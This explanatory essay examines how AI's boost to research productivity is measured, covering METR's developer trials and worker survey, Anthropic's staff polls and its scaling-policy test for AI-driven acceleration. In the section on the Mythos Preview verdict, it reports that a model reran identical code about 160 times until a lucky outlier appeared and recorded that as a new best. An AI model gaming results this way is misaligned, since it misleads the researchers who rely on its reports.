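METR reports that 30–50% of developers withheld at least one task, but we can infer little from this about how much work they withheld. METR thinks that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, and that its estimates are probably lower bounds. If so, the upper rows of the table are more realistic than the last. But the tasks that people dread are likely to be long, so a few could account for a large share of unaided working time. None of these figures allows for the developers who refused to take part.

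In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of the same problem in METR's published data. AI reduced completion time by about 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had forecast AI would shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. It was 25% for the developer who gained most. This fits METR's account, since people would be most likely to withhold the tasks with the highest forecast gains, and AI helped most on those tasks. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no measure of uncertainty.

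TFD also tried a rough correction. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the high end of what METR observed, which gave a time reduction of about 20%, or a task speedup of 1.25. TFD chose values that lean towards a large effect, but the method cannot account for gains bigger than any in the data, such as a job that takes 2 hours instead of 20 (a 90% reduction). The 20% is therefore useful as an illustration but not as an upper limit.

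### Trials of a moving target

Other people who run uplift trials have met similar problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, as METR's second trial was starting. The interviewees discussed studies on subjects including biological risk (the most common), software engineering and medicine. They described nine difficulties, and Paskov and colleagues rated each by how far it stems from traits specific to language models.

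Only keeping the treatment the same throughout a study got the highest rating. Unlike a drug, an AI tool can change during a trial, because the company can update the model or its safety filters at any time. Participants may also switch to a better tool. An average over several months then doesn't measure the effect of any particular tool. METR let developers use whatever tools they liked, so its second trial measured the effect of access to the AI available between August 2025 and the end of data collection, when agents were spreading quickly. One remedy that practitioners suggested is to fix the model version. This gives a clean comparison, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the results appear.

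Paskov and colleagues judged that four other difficulties were familiar from older trials but that the usual remedies don't solve them: finding a proper control group, differences in participants' skill with AI, leakage between the groups, and the effect of participants' expectations. A drug trial can give the control group a placebo, but a developer always knows whether AI is available. Several developers in METR's first trial said that taking part had led them to overuse AI.

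Control groups are also becoming harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their ability to work without it. A trial would then overestimate the speedup because the unaided work had got slower, whereas refusal and withholding lower the estimate. This loss of skill also matters for the progress multiplier, because the imaginary company without AI employs researchers who are used to working without it. Taking AI away from today's developers for an afternoon does not make them equivalent to those researchers.

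The interviews are limited evidence. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, 16 agreed, and only one of those worked at an AI company. AI companies may have run unpublished trials that would change the conclusions, and three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were not expected to be published.

### What METR has tried since

In its February report, METR listed six ways forward, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid trials would attract more participants but cover less of their normal work. Assigning AI use by developer instead of by task would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks, but the first trial was informative because it used real work that the developers chose. The other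 three options were records of people's work, questionnaires, and tests of agents working alone.

METR appears not to have run another trial with a no-AI group since then. It has pursued several of the alternatives, including its large 2026 survey. In an early attempt to use work records, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person.

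This method needs no control group, so nobody can refuse to join one. Its sample is the reverse of the second trial's, since it includes only tasks that people chose to give to an AI. It also relies on a model's estimate of how long those tasks would have taken without AI. METR calls the ratios a soft upper bound and expects the true figure to be substantially lower. For METR's staff and similar people, the true uplift is probably well below 13, but the two methods differ too much in their participants, tools and tasks to use the second trial's result as a lower bound.

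The newest entry in METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its research notes, describes a pilot that compared two AI models instead of work with and without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had AI, so developers who did not want to work without it had no reason to avoid the trial. The outcome was the script's speed, which developers could not misreport, and the task was real AI engineering.

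Such a design measures how much better one model is than another, but the progress multiplier needs a comparison with work done without AI. Testing each new model against the last and chaining the results could in principle get back to an early baseline. But a single task may favour one model, and errors would accumulate along the chain.

### From a task speedup to a progress multiplier

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure a task speedup, and the size of that speedup would depend on which tasks the trial included. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of what they produce. METR (2026) gives an example in which the three are 67%, 200% and 124%, respectively.

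The numbers fit a worker who divides the week evenly between two kinds of work, one of which AI makes five times faster. Work that used to fill a week now takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of a week, a gain of 67%. If the worker keeps dividing the week evenly, they do five times as much of the kind AI speeds up and the same amount of the other. Without AI, that would take 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 weeks, a gain of 200%. If the value of the output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, it rises by a factor of √5, a gain of 124%.

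METR's first trial was closest to the 67% measure, because developers mostly brought work that their projects needed anyway. Such a measure tends to understate the gain in value, since it leaves out the benefit of doing more of what AI does well. The transcript study is closer to the 200% measure and tends to overstate the gain. The second trial falls between the two, because some developers told METR that having agents had changed which tasks they attempted.

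The developers in METR's first trial also differ from staff at frontier AI companies. They were experts on old, large codebases with strict standards, and of the tasks from projects that Becker and colleagues name, only 12 came from libraries for building large language models (GPT-NeoX and Hugging Face's Transformers). Staff at frontier companies write many short-lived scripts for experiments, often in new code, and may have stronger models than the public does. They are also among the people least likely to volunteer for a trial that requires some work without AI. These differences suggest that AI speeds up coding at frontier companies more than METR measured. Paradis and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with Google's software engineers, who were about 21% faster with AI. But Becker and colleagues class that trial's work as artificial, and the AI tools dated from 2024 or earlier,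 so the result is weak evidence about engineers' normal work with current agents.

Coding is also only part of research. METR's developers worked on tasks they had already decided were worth doing, and did not have to come up with research ideas or wait for large experiments. If the 1.22 for returning developers applied to the researcher in the earlier example, who spends 40% of the week on coding, researcher uplift would be 1.08, and with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 the progress multiplier would be 1.04. Even the largest figure in the table above, 1.89, would give a multiplier of only about 1.12. Both calculations assume that AI does not help with the other 60% of the week, and timing coding tasks would not measure any help it gave in choosing experiments.

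## METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers

METR's trials lost many of the developers who depend most on AI, and they covered only coding. A survey avoids both problems because nobody has to give up AI to answer it, and the questions can cover everything a person does at work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. When it asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. When it asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was 3 times.

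### Who answered and what METR asked

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years, used AI to program for 19 months, and used coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of them, on average $200 each.

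About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey may have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were more likely to answer, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* covers a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey of workers in many occupations. The bank asked those who used AI how much longer their tasks would have taken without it, and estimated a productivity gain of about 5%. Much of the difference from METR's figures must be real, since programmers have more use for AI than most workers do. Staff at frontier AI companies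 may also differ from METR's sample, and METR wants to repeat the survey with them.

METR asked three questions about value, which it defined as whatever respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

- **Months:** how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver "equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month".
- **Copies:** if their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
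- **Fraction of value:** a version that METR designed so that the answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the months answer. Someone who would need two months should answer one half.

A fourth question concerned speed, meaning how much longer the respondents' tasks would have taken them without AI.

### Why speed answers should be higher

The speed question requires the imaginary worker without AI to do the same tasks, while the months question only requires that worker to produce something equally valuable, so they can drop any task that isn't worth doing by hand. Doing the same tasks would produce equal value, but there may be quicker ways, so the months answer should never be larger than the speed answer if respondents know how long things take and choose their tasks sensibly.

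METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week making a small website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 156/40, or 3.9.

The academic's choices put limits on the value uplift. Since they spent 4 hours on the website, it was presumably worth at least 4 hours of their ordinary work. Since they would not have spent 120 hours making it by hand, it was worth less than 120 hours. The value uplift is therefore between 1 and 3.9. If an older AI tool had already cut the job to 20 hours and the academic still hadn't made the website, it was worth less than 20 hours of ordinary work, and the value uplift is below (36 + 20)/40 = 1.4.

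Cunningham and Whitfill describe a similar experience of one of METR's own researchers, who began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had sped up the job, but not by enough for him to bother. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for such tasks, time saved can overstate value without limit.

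Epoch AI found signs of the same thing in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had language models estimate how long each contribution from 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

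Weighting the savings by how people divided their time before AI does not fully solve the problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times faster, so they multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5. METR objects that each "task" is a broad category, such as translating documents. Within a category, people may switch to whatever AI does best, so a fivefold speedup on the translations they give to Claude may not apply to the translations they used to do.

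Giving every participant the same task rules out substitution, because nobody can inflate the speedup by switching to easier work. In METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. But METR chose the task, so the result does not show how much a faster script is worth to a research team.

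A survey that asks only about speed will therefore tend to overstate the rise in value, and the error can grow as AI improves. Suppose a new model lets the academic make a website in one hour instead of four, and they now make four a week. The week's tasks would take 36 + 480 = 516 hours by hand, so speed uplift rises from 3.9 to 12.9. But the academic made only one website a week when each took four hours, so each of the other three must be worth less than four hours of ordinary work. Value uplift is still below (36 + 20 + 12)/40 = 1.7.

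Substitution weakens the AI Futures Project's case for taking a growth rate from Anthropic's staff surveys, because it is a reason to expect that the staff's overestimates have grown. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff count the time their present tasks would have taken without AI. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* has questions about time spent and output volume, and lists lines of code as an example of output.

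The gains in speed and value may also not fall in the expected order. People choose tasks by the gain they expect from AI, but their expectations may be wrong, and they may spend time on a tool to learn it. AI can also make valuable work possible that a person could not have done, which a comparison of times misses. Some respondents may answer the speed question by thinking of the tasks they did before AI, so their answers would understate the rise in value.

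### The answers

Respondents also recalled their value uplift in March 2025 and forecast their uplift for March 2027. The table converts the medians into progress multipliers using Greenblatt's rule with a labour exponent of 0.55. The conversion assumes that everyone at a company gains as much as the median respondent and that the answers are accurate.

| What respondents estimated | Median uplift | Implied progress multiplier |
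|---|---|---|
| Value, March 2025 (recalled) | 1.3 | 1.16 |
| Value, spring 2026 (three questions) | 1.4–2 | 1.20–1.46 |
| Value, March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| Speed, spring 2026 | 3 | 1.83 |

A company that asked only about speed would conclude that its software progress had nearly doubled. The answers about value imply a gain of 20–46%, depending only on how METR worded the question.

As expected, the speed answers were higher than the value answers, but METR was surprised that the gap was not larger, because it had expected many cases like the academic's website. The gap may have been smaller because people answered the value questions partly by thinking about speed, which METR says survey respondents commonly do. If so, the value answers are too high as well.

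The recalled and forecast figures also suggest a slower rise than some forecasters assume. The gain over working without AI grew from 0.3 to 1 in the year to March 2026, doubling about every seven months. Respondents expected it to reach only 1.5 a year later, a doubling time of about 20 months. At Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, a gain of 1 would grow to more than 5 in a year, though his figure is for coding alone. Respondents may be poor at forecasting this and may misremember how much AI helped them a year earlier.

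March 2025 is the one date in the series for which METR also has a measurement. The 1.3 that respondents recalled for that date is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, although the trial found that AI was slowing them down. The trial's developers were different people doing different work, so the trial does not show that the survey's respondents were wrong.

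### Checking the answers against each other

METR gave each response points for suspicious answers and removed the 10 out of 359 (3%) that had more than five points. Respondents got three points, for instance, for claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind. The test was lenient, though, since someone whose answers to the months and copies questions differed tenfold got only two points for it. Only about a third of respondents had no points, and by far the most common fault was reporting shares of working time that added up to at least 150%. Most of METR's main results do not depend on the cut-off, though the median speed answer can change.

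The answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated. This suggests that respondents had some stable idea of how much AI helped them, though they may also have noticed that METR was checking and kept their answers consistent. The fraction and months questions should have given results of about the same size, but the results differed meaningfully.

METR had also expected the copies answers to be higher than the months answers, because dividing work among several people takes extra time. The survey did not clearly show this, so some respondents may not have considered the time needed to coordinate. Even perfect agreement between the answers would show only that people had a consistent belief, which could still be wrong. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's help both before and after doing the work.

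### METR's staff and the highest answers

METR suggests four explanations for why its own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group:

- They know about the gap between perceived and measured speedup, and correct for it.
- They know about the gap and correct too much.
- They do different work from other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to the work that AI helps with most.

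METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that everyone else's answers are too high. A surveyor could test the effect of knowing about the gap by telling a random half of respondents about it before they answer. That would show how much the knowledge lowers people's answers, but not whether the lower answers are more accurate.

Differences in response rate may also explain why other groups gave higher answers than METR's staff. The staff were far more likely to respond than the people METR emailed, so their answers probably represent their whole group better. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer, the other groups' answers would be higher even if nobody misjudged their own uplift.

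METR also examined the seven respondents who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this showed higher output more than higher value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

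METR therefore did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. Its judgements were informal, and a respondent's most valuable work may not be public. The check is also weak evidence about the medians, because the seven are only 2% of the sample and removing them would hardly change the medians. Smaller overestimates, such as answering 2 when the truth was 1.3, would be much harder to catch and could affect the medians far more.

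### What people would give up to keep AI

If AI doubles the value of someone's work, they should be reluctant to lose access to it, so METR asked respondents what it would take for them to give up their AI tools (willingness-to-accept questions). The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month.

If pay were proportional to output, a worker whose output would fall by 29% without AI would have a value uplift of 1/(1 − 0.29), or about 1.4. This matches the lowest of the three value medians, but METR considers the evidence weak. Employers receive most of the benefit when employees produce more, so an employee might give up very little pay for a tool that doubles their output. People may also pay to avoid tedious work, which could make the tool worth more to them than the extra output. The answers varied widely, and some people said they would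 give up more than their whole salary. METR also did not know respondents' salaries, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate them from employer and location.

Respondents did not actually have to give up any salary, so they had little reason to answer carefully. METR suggests actually taking away AI access for a month from some respondents, each with a known probability of losing it. It would also ask what access is worth to employers, and what respondents would give up to keep other productivity tools. If people said they would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar, the figure for AI would mean much less.

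### Asking managers instead

METR advises AI companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research to ask about value and survey enough people. The advice to ask about value follows from the substitution argument, and the gap between the medians supports it, though METR acknowledges that people find value harder to estimate than speed. METR prefers surveying managers to surveying individual staff because managers help decide how much to spend on AI tools, and it thinks their answers might be better grounded and less biased.

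Managers can see whether their team's code and experiments lead anywhere, which an individual may not know. But like individuals, they cannot observe the team working without AI, and they see less of the time spent checking its output. Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity* reports a survey of 700 practitioners and managers by Harness, which sells software to engineering teams. Of the engineering leaders, 89% said productivity had improved with AI, and 89% said their measurements accurately reflected AI's effect. Yet 94% said those measurements left out important factors, such as time spent checking AI's work. A manager who relies on such measurements may therefore be more confident than an engineer but no more accurate.

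Surveys outside AI companies differ on whether managers or their staff are more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years, but the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three. According to Klement on Investing's *High hopes*, the executives put the gain so far at 0.3% on average, while a separate survey of American employees gave 0.5% so far and 0.9% to come. The executives were more cautious about the past than the employees and more optimistic about the future. By contrast, Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* reports that managers say AI makes them more productive, while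 workers say it doesn't.

These firms use AI far less than AI companies do, so the size of their gains doesn't show how much an AI lab gains. Managers at an AI company also have a stake in the answer. A high figure helps sell the company's products, and at Anthropic a low one keeps the company below its twofold threshold. It would be safer to ask managers and their staff the same question about the same team, and to treat any difference between their answers as a sign of how uncertain both are. Comparing what a company pays for its staff's AI use with what it would pay to hire more people may give better evidence than either answer.

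METR has since studied whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks on the study, from August to October 2026, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team reviewed employee surveys and data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which limits how far outsiders can check those conclusions.

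## Anthropic's staff surveys and its test for a twofold acceleration

In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI raised their productivity by 50% on average. By the spring of 2026, the estimate had risen to about fourfold. But in April 2026 the company concluded that AI was not doubling the pace of its progress, and in September it still rated the risk from automated research as low. Both the staff and the company can be right only if a large gain in each person's productivity produces a much smaller gain for the whole laboratory.

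### The 2025 study

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. For a year earlier, they recalled figures of 28% and 20%. One in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

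Amdahl's law converts these answers into a task speedup. If Claude helped only with the work people used it for, an overall gain of 50% means it made that work about 2.3 times as fast. The figures respondents recalled for a year earlier imply about 2.5. By this estimate, Claude helped no more with each task than it had a year before, and the overall gain rose only because people used it for twice as much of their work. They may have started using it for harder tasks, where it saved less time. If respondents meant only the work they did with Claude when they answered 50%, the overall gain was about 25%.

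Staff also rated how Claude changed the time they spent and the amount they produced on each kind of task. They reported slightly less time and much more output. Some spent longer on tasks with Claude, mostly because they had to clean up its code or work out what the code did. Staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with, which is about 16% of all their work (0.27 × 0.59). This included documentation, small tools and interactive data dashboards, for which time saved is a poor measure of value. Anthropic regards a 67% rise in merged code changes per engineer per day, after its engineers adopted Claude Code, as rough corroboration of the 50%. But small fixes also raise that count, so it doesn't measure how much the extra work was worth.

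Anthropic recruited 68 of the respondents through posts on its internal Slack channels. For the other 64, it messaged 207 people on 20 teams across research and product, and 31% answered. It chose the teams to cover different parts of the company, but the people most enthusiastic about Claude may still have been the most likely to reply. The survey was also not anonymous, and the respondents work for the company that sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and adds that people may misremember how they worked a year ago.

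### Polls for the system cards

Several of the system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with each new model, include a staff poll. For the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic polled fewer than 20 people, all heavy users of its tools. Their median estimate was that AI doubled their productivity, and the mean was above threefold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a poll of 16 staff, whose estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Without the 700% answer, the mean would be about 115%. The median was a doubling in both polls, so they show no improvement from one model to the next, though samples this small could easily miss one.

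The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports two surveys. In the first, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not hold those discussions.

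In the second survey, Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean of about 4 is the source of the fourfold figure. METR describes this survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

The polls' results of 1.5, 2 and 4 are not directly comparable, because the polls differ in who answered and in how Anthropic averaged the answers. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary mean and is never larger. The Opus 4.6 poll had an ordinary mean of 2.5, so its geometric mean was at most 2.5, and the rise to the Mythos poll's geometric mean of 4 was at least 1.6-fold. However, 16 people and 130 people on Slack may be quite different groups.

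Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for publishing the fourfold figure with almost no detail. He asked what the question was, how long people spent on it and whether Anthropic believed the answer. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that it was consistent with its experience of the model. Greenblatt thought that well-informed employees would put the uplift nearer 1.5 than 4, and wrote that a true fourfold uplift would cut his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Anthropic later included an extended survey about Mythos in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect Mythos to become a full replacement for an entry-level engineer, but they were almost evenly split on whether it would manage week-long tasks with unclear goals.

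### What the test requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds at which a model's abilities would create serious new risks. Under version 3.1 of the policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The Mythos card describes the second condition roughly as compressing two years of progress into one.

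Only acceleration that AI causes counts towards the second condition. Doubling the pace of progress by hiring people or buying chips would not meet it, because the aim is to detect a loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic also wants the threshold to trigger early, before such a loop produces extreme acceleration. Because returns to research effort diminish over time, it expects that progress would double only after output per person had much more than doubled.

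Anthropic used to rely partly on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them was unlikely to be able to speed up research dramatically. Recent models pass the top human thresholds on all of these tasks, so the tasks can no longer rule out a dramatic speedup. Anthropic now first checks whether its models are improving faster than before. If they are not, it infers that AI can't be accelerating progress. If they are, it investigates whether AI is the cause.

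That inference holds only if progress without AI would have continued at its old pace. If ideas were getting harder to find and unassisted progress had slowed to half its former speed, AI could be doubling the pace of research while the models improved no faster than before. Anthropic uses diminishing returns to explain why large productivity gains add little to progress, but diminishing returns could also keep its first check from detecting an acceleration.

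### The verdict on Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview did not pass the first check. On an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic found that its models had improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos as in the period before that, depending on where it placed the break. The company gave four reasons to think that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the advances behind Mythos. They said they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic could not publish the details because the research was commercially sensitive, but it shared more with outside reviewers.

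Another reason was that the jump in capability reflects help from earlier models, while the test concerns what Mythos itself will do for later research. Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. His objection is sound, but it matters only if AI caused part of the jump, and the interviews suggest it did not.

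Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that following up only positive claims introduces a selection effect, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had failed to notice. Its remark that clarifying conversations would lower the answers in the 18-person survey is open to the same objection, because checking only for overstatement cannot reveal understatement.

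The remaining reason was that the fourfold productivity gain would not double the pace of progress, because testing promising ideas at scale also takes compute. Anthropic combined the survey with its estimate of how much progress depends on researchers' output and got a multiplier below 2.

But the company based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. The officer concluded that Mythos was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic illustrated this with examples of the model's failures. In one, after optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code until it got a lucky outlier, which it recorded as a new best.

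Anthropic uses a judgement about whether AI could replace staff to help assess whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. It argues that so much talent and compute already goes into improving models that a dramatic acceleration would require AI either to stand in for many senior researchers or to have extreme skill in some core area of research, which staff would notice. Amdahl's law partly supports this argument. For a researcher who codes for half the week, even instant coding gives an uplift of only 2, which is a progress multiplier of 1.46 with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55. To double the pace of progress, AI would have to help with much more than coding, or researchers would have to reorganise their work to take advantage of fast coding.

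Kwa quotes a stronger version of the verdict, that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and that the basis for it was hard to make clear to outsiders.

### How a fourfold gain can mean less than twofold progress

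Greenblatt converts Anthropic's survey figure with his rule for software progress, then averages in the third of AI progress he attributes to growth in training compute. The table gives his conversion for a fourfold uplift, for two ways the survey might overstate it, and for the uplifts that would meet the threshold.

| Case | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
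| Survey taken literally | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Staff overestimate by 1.5, as METR's developers did in 2025 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Fourfold gain on only half of the work | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Uplift that doubles software progress | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Uplift that doubles overall progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

If the test concerns the overall pace of AI progress, even a true fourfold uplift would not double it, so the conclusion that the pace has not doubled needs no correction for over-reporting. If the test concerns software progress alone, a true fourfold uplift would cross the threshold, which Kwa puts at about 3.5. The conclusion would then hold only if staff overestimated their uplift by more than about 14%. They probably did if, as METR suspects, they reported speed and not value. In METR's own survey, the median speed answer was 1.5 to 2 times the median value answers.

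The row for half of the work fits the remark that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering. If engineering is half of the work, and AI made it four times faster and helped with nothing else, the uplift is 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Mythos. Company-wide uplift could be lower still, because a team whose members each work four times as fast will still wait for any step that has not sped up.

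The conclusion is less secure if labour matters more than Greenblatt thinks. With a labour exponent of 0.7, which he considers somewhat plausible, a true fourfold uplift would speed up software progress 2.6 times and overall progress 2.1 times, crossing the threshold on either measure. If staff overestimated the uplift by a factor of 1.5, software progress would speed up just under 2 times. The conclusion therefore requires either that staff overestimated or that compute limits research at least as much as Greenblatt assumes. For the acceleration to be "well short" of the threshold, one of these must hold by a wide margin, or both to some extent.

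Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical, because his constants give 5.3 and he understood that the AI Futures Project's model would give about 8. To get 40 from a rule like his, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25 if overall progress includes the growth of training compute, and 0.19 if it does not. Both are below 0.3, the lowest value he considers plausible.

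The gap is somewhat narrower than it looks. At an exponent of 0.3, the uplift needed to double overall progress is 21, which might count as roughly an order of magnitude above 4. A different kind of bottleneck could raise the requirement further. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of a research project's time and waiting for chips takes up the other 45%, with no overlap. If staff work speeds up u times, research speeds up 1/(0.55/u + 0.45) times. A fourfold uplift then speeds up software progress 1.7 times, doubling software progress takes an 11-fold uplift, and no uplift could speed it up more than 2.2 times. Anthropic also allows for diminishing returns, which Greenblatt sets aside by considering only the rate of progress at one moment.

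Anthropic may have had something like this in mind, but it has not published the estimates behind its figure. Greenblatt asked the company either to write up its model, even informally, or to let third parties review it privately. He also offered a more charitable reading, in which the survey mostly captures staff impressions and 40 is just the answer they would likely give once progress had actually doubled. The figure would then be a guess that needs checking against other evidence as the answers rise.

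### Verdicts on later models

Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after Mythos Preview, fell almost exactly on Anthropic's earlier capability trend. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, remained well below its human engineers in automated research and that its capabilities were on the expected trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access model released with Mythos 5. If the June assessment was right, Opus 5 should not cross the threshold either. In September, Anthropic again assessed the risk from automated research as low for Claude Mythos 5.1 and still judged the model to be well below its researchers and engineers.

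The June finding about the trend would be more reassuring if Anthropic meant the trend from before Mythos Preview, because a model on that line gives no sign of acceleration. A line drawn through Mythos Preview would be steeper, and later models on it would be sustaining the faster pace. It would then matter whether AI had caused that pace, which cannot be determined from the interviews about Mythos Preview for models built with its help.

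### Who checks, and whether the test would trigger in time

METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before release, and Anthropic took their findings into account. In another external test, researchers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to find and implement the four insights. But they noted that the problem was unusually easy to check, and that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic says METR's testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with the company's conclusion about that model.

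These tests show what a model can do, but not how much faster a company moves because of it. To measure that, an outsider needs access to staff and internal records. METR had such access in its 2026 study of Anthropic, though the company's redactions keep others from checking most of the key evidence. Greenblatt would also like third parties to run the staff surveys, with the same questions at every company. He cares less about an unbiased sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, whereas METR stresses both a sufficient sample and careful definitions. A survey could do both by sampling widely and reporting the best-informed respondents' answers separately.

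Even a fair judge might declare the threshold crossed too late. Kwa estimates that researcher uplift would have to reach about 3.5, which would basically require AI to do over 90% of the coding. Meanwhile compute is tripling every year. If it grew eightfold over the two years in which uplift reached 3.5, Greenblatt's rule would give

3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 2 × 2.55 = 5.1,

so research would be going about five times as fast as at the start before the test triggered. Anthropic excludes the 2.55 because it comes from chips, and that makes sense for detecting a loop of AI improving AI. It makes less sense for judging how much time society has to adapt, since the total pace matters there whatever causes it. The separation isn't entirely clean either. Cunningham and colleagues model a second loop, in which the economic output of better AI pays for more compute, so AI may be responsible for part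 of the 2.55 as well.

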